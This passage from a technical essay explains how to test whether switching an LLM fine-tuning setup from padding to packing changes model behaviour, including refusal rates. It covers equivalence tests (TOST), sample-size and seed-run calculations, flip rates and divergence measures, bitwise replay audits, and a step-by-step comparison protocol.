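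TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one update. According to the University of Michigan (2025), where its developers work, existing methods caught only two. Wen and colleagues point out that when training code is compared with other training code, both programs may contain the same mistake. They compare with the model's official release instead, but their gradient check doesn't work for a model that has no suitable reference implementation.

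Some tools prove equivalence rather than testing it. TrainVerify, by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), proves that a plan for splitting training across GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification. TTrace rejects a proof-based method because programs with custom GPU kernels are too hard to translate into equations. A checker by Yang and colleagues compares the compiled code of two individual kernels and declares them equivalent only if they always return the same bits. It sometimes fails to recognize equivalent kernels.

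Other tools help find the cause once two runs differ. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al.) compares large training runs bit for bit, because the loss averages over so many operations that it reveals little about where the runs diverged.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't evidence of equivalence

Once two setups pass the single-update tests, the developer still needs to know whether the trained models behave alike. Suppose one model refuses 396 of 440 harmful requests (90.0 percent) and another refuses 378 (85.9 percent). If the results are independent, the 4.1-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 8.4 points, so the second model could be just as safe, or it could comply with about eight more harmful requests in every hundred.

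A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. Small samples rarely provide strong evidence, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "equivalent" is more likely to conclude that two setups are equivalent if the test is smaller. With 50 prompts per model, even refusal rates of 90 and 80 percent wouldn't differ significantly.

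### Two one-sided tests

The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, instead assumes that the setups differ and requires evidence that they don't. The developer first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that will count as no difference. The data must then reject both the possibility that the true difference is δ or more and the possibility that it is −δ or less. With an observed difference d and a standard error SE, both tests succeed at the 5 percent level if

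(δ − d)/SE > 1.645 and (d + δ)/SE > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −δ and δ. In the example with 440 prompts, that interval runs from 0.5 to 7.7 points, so the models fail an equivalence test with a margin of six points. The ordinary test found no significant difference either, so the data are inconclusive.

Two models can also differ by a statistically significant amount and still count as equivalent. If each model is tested on 20,000 prompts and they refuse 90.0 and 89.2 percent of them, the difference is statistically significant, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs only from 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The models therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points, because the whole interval lies within that margin.

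To have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the margin must be at least (1.645 + 1.282) × SE. The 1.282 leaves a 10 percent chance of failing on each side. If both models refuse with probability p and each answers n independent prompts, then SE² = 2p(1 − p)/n, so

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.927/δ)²

For a refusal rate of 90 percent and a margin of two points, this gives 0.18 × (2.927/0.02)², or about 3,900 prompts per model. SORRY-Bench, one of the safety tests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, has 440 prompts, so the smallest margin with the same chance of passing is about six points. It covers 44 kinds of risk. If each kind has ten prompts, the refusal rate for one kind could fall by 50 points while the overall rate fell by just over one.

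These sample sizes depend on several assumptions:

- The true difference is zero. If it is one point, which is well within the two-point margin, a test with 3,900 prompts per model passes only about 42 percent of the time.
- The prompts are independent. Suppose the 3,900 prompts come from 100 jailbreak templates with 39 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 38 × 0.1 = 4.8 times as large, so the test is only as informative as one with about 800 independent prompts and supports a margin of 4.4 points.
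- The two models' results are unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts and disagree on only 6 percent of them, rather than the 18 percent expected by chance, about 1,300 prompts are enough for a two-point margin.

A developer who only wants to show that refusals haven't fallen can run one of the two tests, which takes about 2,800 prompts per model instead of 3,900. But that test wouldn't reveal a model that had started refusing too much.

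Statistics can't determine the margin. At a 90 percent refusal rate, a drop of two points means 12 harmful replies per hundred requests instead of 10. At 99 percent, the same drop triples them, from 1 to 3. A half-point margin would make more sense at 99 percent, but it requires about 6,800 prompts per model. The developer needs to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can find a margin that they pass.

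### Counting runs instead of prompts

Testing two models on more prompts makes the comparison between them more precise, but it doesn't show how other models trained the same way would behave. With 3,900 prompts, a developer could show that one packed model and one padded model refuse about equally often. Another pair trained with different seeds might give a different result. To draw a conclusion about packing, the developer has to treat each training run as one observation.

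If s is the seed spread, measured as a standard deviation, and each setup has R runs, the standard error of the difference between the averages is s√(2/R). TOST then needs approximately

R = 2 × (s/δ)² × 2.927²

With a seed spread of three points and a margin of three points, this gives 17.1 runs per setup. Because the developer must also estimate the spread from the same runs, the requirement rises to about 18 per setup, or 36 in total. It would be about nine per setup for a spread of two points and about 32 for a spread of four, and spreads from two to four points cover the range suggested by the refusal measurements described earlier. With five runs per setup and a spread of three points, the margin must be at least about six points to give an 80 percent chance of passing.

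The calculation assumes independent runs, roughly normally distributed scores with the same spread in both setups, and a true difference of zero. If every run is tested on the same prompts, the conclusion applies only to those prompts.

Sampling more replies from each model can reduce the number of training runs needed. The observed spread in scores combines real differences between models with noise from random replies. With 190 prompts, this noise can reach 2.2 points. If the models vary by two points, the observed spread is √(2² + 2.2²), or about three. Sampling many more replies would bring the spread close to two and cut the number of training runs needed by about half.

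### Equal averages, different answers

Two models that both refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests can agree on every request or disagree on as many as 200.

| Number of requests | Complete overlap | Chance overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models refuse | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Only one model refuses | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Neither model refuses | 100 | 10 | 0 |

In all three cases, the difference in refusal rates is exactly zero. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting such disagreements when comparing a compressed model with the original. It defines a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 7 percent of answers become wrong and 6 percent become right, accuracy falls by only one point, but the flip rate is 13 percent. Earlier work on compressed BERT models used a similar measure called "label loyalty."

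Flips reveal nothing about changes too small to alter an answer. For these, a developer can compare the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, two common measures are

total variation = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

KL divergence = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

A change with a larger KL divergence can have a smaller effect on behavior. Suppose the model opens its reply with either a refusal or "Sure". If the probability of a refusal falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the total variation is 0.04, the KL divergence is 0.003, and the most probable opening changes from a refusal to "Sure". If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94, the total variation is still 0.04 and the KL divergence is 0.019, but the most probable opening is still a refusal.

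*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the flip rate in compressed models is roughly equal to the total variation and is related to KL divergence by a power law. It also cites a finding that KL divergence reflects how much two models disagree but not in which direction. A developer concerned about safety therefore needs to count changes toward compliance separately from changes toward refusal.

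Disagreement between a packed and a padded model means little without a baseline, because two padded models with different seeds also disagree. Suppose a random padded run refuses a given request with probability a and a random packed run refuses it with probability b. Two padded runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two packed runs with probability 2b(1 − b), and one of each with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The disagreement between the setups exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly

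(a − b)²

Suppose packing raises the chance of refusal by ten points on half of the requests and lowers it by ten points on the other half. The average refusal rate doesn't change, and disagreement between models rises by only one percentage point. Detecting this change would take many runs and many prompts, and a comparison of two models would almost certainly miss it.

### What identical bits can certify

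If two programs produce identical weights from the same data and seed, the models are the same, even in behaviors nobody thought to test. Statistical equivalence is weaker because it covers only the measured behaviors and allows differences within the margin. But it applies across seeds, and it is the only option for changes such as packing, which regroup floating-point sums and so change the exact weights even when the code is correct.

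Donaghy and colleagues' OPEN-1B shows that exact comparison can extend to individual training updates. They published the training data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 updates. An ordinary GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer is enough to replay an update. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so a single machine can repeat in sequence what the cluster did in parallel.

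A successful replay shows that an update followed the declared procedure, but auditors who replay only some updates can miss a falsified one. If they replay a random 10 percent of the run's 80,957 updates, a single falsified update has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, because every later update follows correctly from the falsified weights. Arun and colleagues describe a more targeted search for cases where two companies have carried out the same training and disagree about the result. The search compares fingerprints of saved weights to find the first update where the runs differ, and then finds the first operation that differs within that update. A referee with little computing power can then recompute that one operation.

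A replay can't show that the declared procedure is sound. During the development of OPEN-1B, the 8-bit attention code gave a gradient of zero for the queries, and every replay would have reproduced that error exactly. The team noticed it only because the overall gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens.

Requiring bitwise agreement across different hardware also slows training considerably. OPEN-1B trained at about a fifth of the speed of optimized PyTorch on the same six machines. On a single type of GPU, deterministic kernels can add very little overhead.

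Exact comparison is the better way to check whether a rewritten data loader or a restart from a saved copy changes anything, because two runs can answer the question for the tested data and seed. Even if each run takes five times the normal compute, two use less than the 36 ordinary runs in the statistical example. For packing, gradient accumulation or a new number format, only repeated runs can show whether the trained models behave alike, though exact comparison is still useful for checking individual parts, as in the test that replaces a neighboring example.

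### A protocol for turning on packing

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on data that include refusals, and wants to switch from padding to packing to save time. The following procedure tests whether the switch changes the model's behavior.

1. Write down what should stay fixed. The loss is a token mean over the global batch, and both setups use the same examples, learning rate schedule and approximate number of updates. If ten examples fit into a packed row, each update needs about a tenth as many rows. No example may be split between rows.

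2. Choose the measurements and margins. A reasonable set is the refusal rate on direct harmful requests, the refusal rate on jailbreaks, the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and accuracy on capability questions of similar difficulty. XSTest, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues used in part, contains 250 harmless requests of the required kind. In this example, the margin is three points for each measurement.

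3. Compare the data. For every example, the packed and padded versions should contain the same tokens and train on the same ones, and the packed version should never train on a prediction that crosses a boundary.

4. Run the single-update tests on a batch that includes short refusals and long answers. Compare gradients in 32 bits and in the training format, replace neighboring examples, and change the micro-batch size. Then insert a known fault, such as a missing mask, to confirm that the tests detect it. Any unexplained failure ends the comparison until the developer has fixed the cause.

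5. Train for a few hundred updates with packing in an independent program and compare the held-out loss with that of the usual program. If no such program is available, a simple single-GPU version without fast kernels is the next best option.

6. Measure the seed spread with about five padded runs, and use it to calculate how many runs the chosen margins require. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so it is wise to plan for a somewhat larger spread.

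7. Train the full set of models with different seeds. Test them all with the same text-generation software, GPU type, length limit and judge. People should also label a sample of replies without knowing which setup produced them.

8. Apply TOST to each of the four measurements, using runs as the unit. Packing passes only if all four do. This rule doesn't require a stricter significance level, but it does require more runs. If each test has an 80 percent chance of passing and the results are independent, all four pass only 41 percent of the time. With a seed spread of three points on every measurement, about 27 runs per setup would restore the overall chance to 80 percent.

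9. Compare the models prompt by prompt. The developer should look for kinds of harmful request on which the packed models comply more often and compare disagreement between the setups with disagreement between seeds. If the model will go through preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards, several models from each setup should go through it too, followed by the same safety tests.

Few developers can do 54 fine-tuning runs to approve a change that is supposed to save time. They could do the repeated runs on a smaller model of the same design and train the full-sized model once or twice, though variation between seeds and sensitivity to packing may differ with size. They could also accept a wider margin, or make no general claim about packing and test only the model they plan to release, using several thousand prompts. The tests in steps 3 and 4 take almost no compute by comparison,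 so there is little reason to skip them.

If the full comparison shows a difference larger than the margin, the developer can repeat it with padding-free batching, which keeps the original examples in each update. If the difference disappears, the likely cause is how packing groups examples into updates. If it remains, the developer should look again for leakage or a wrong weight in the loss.
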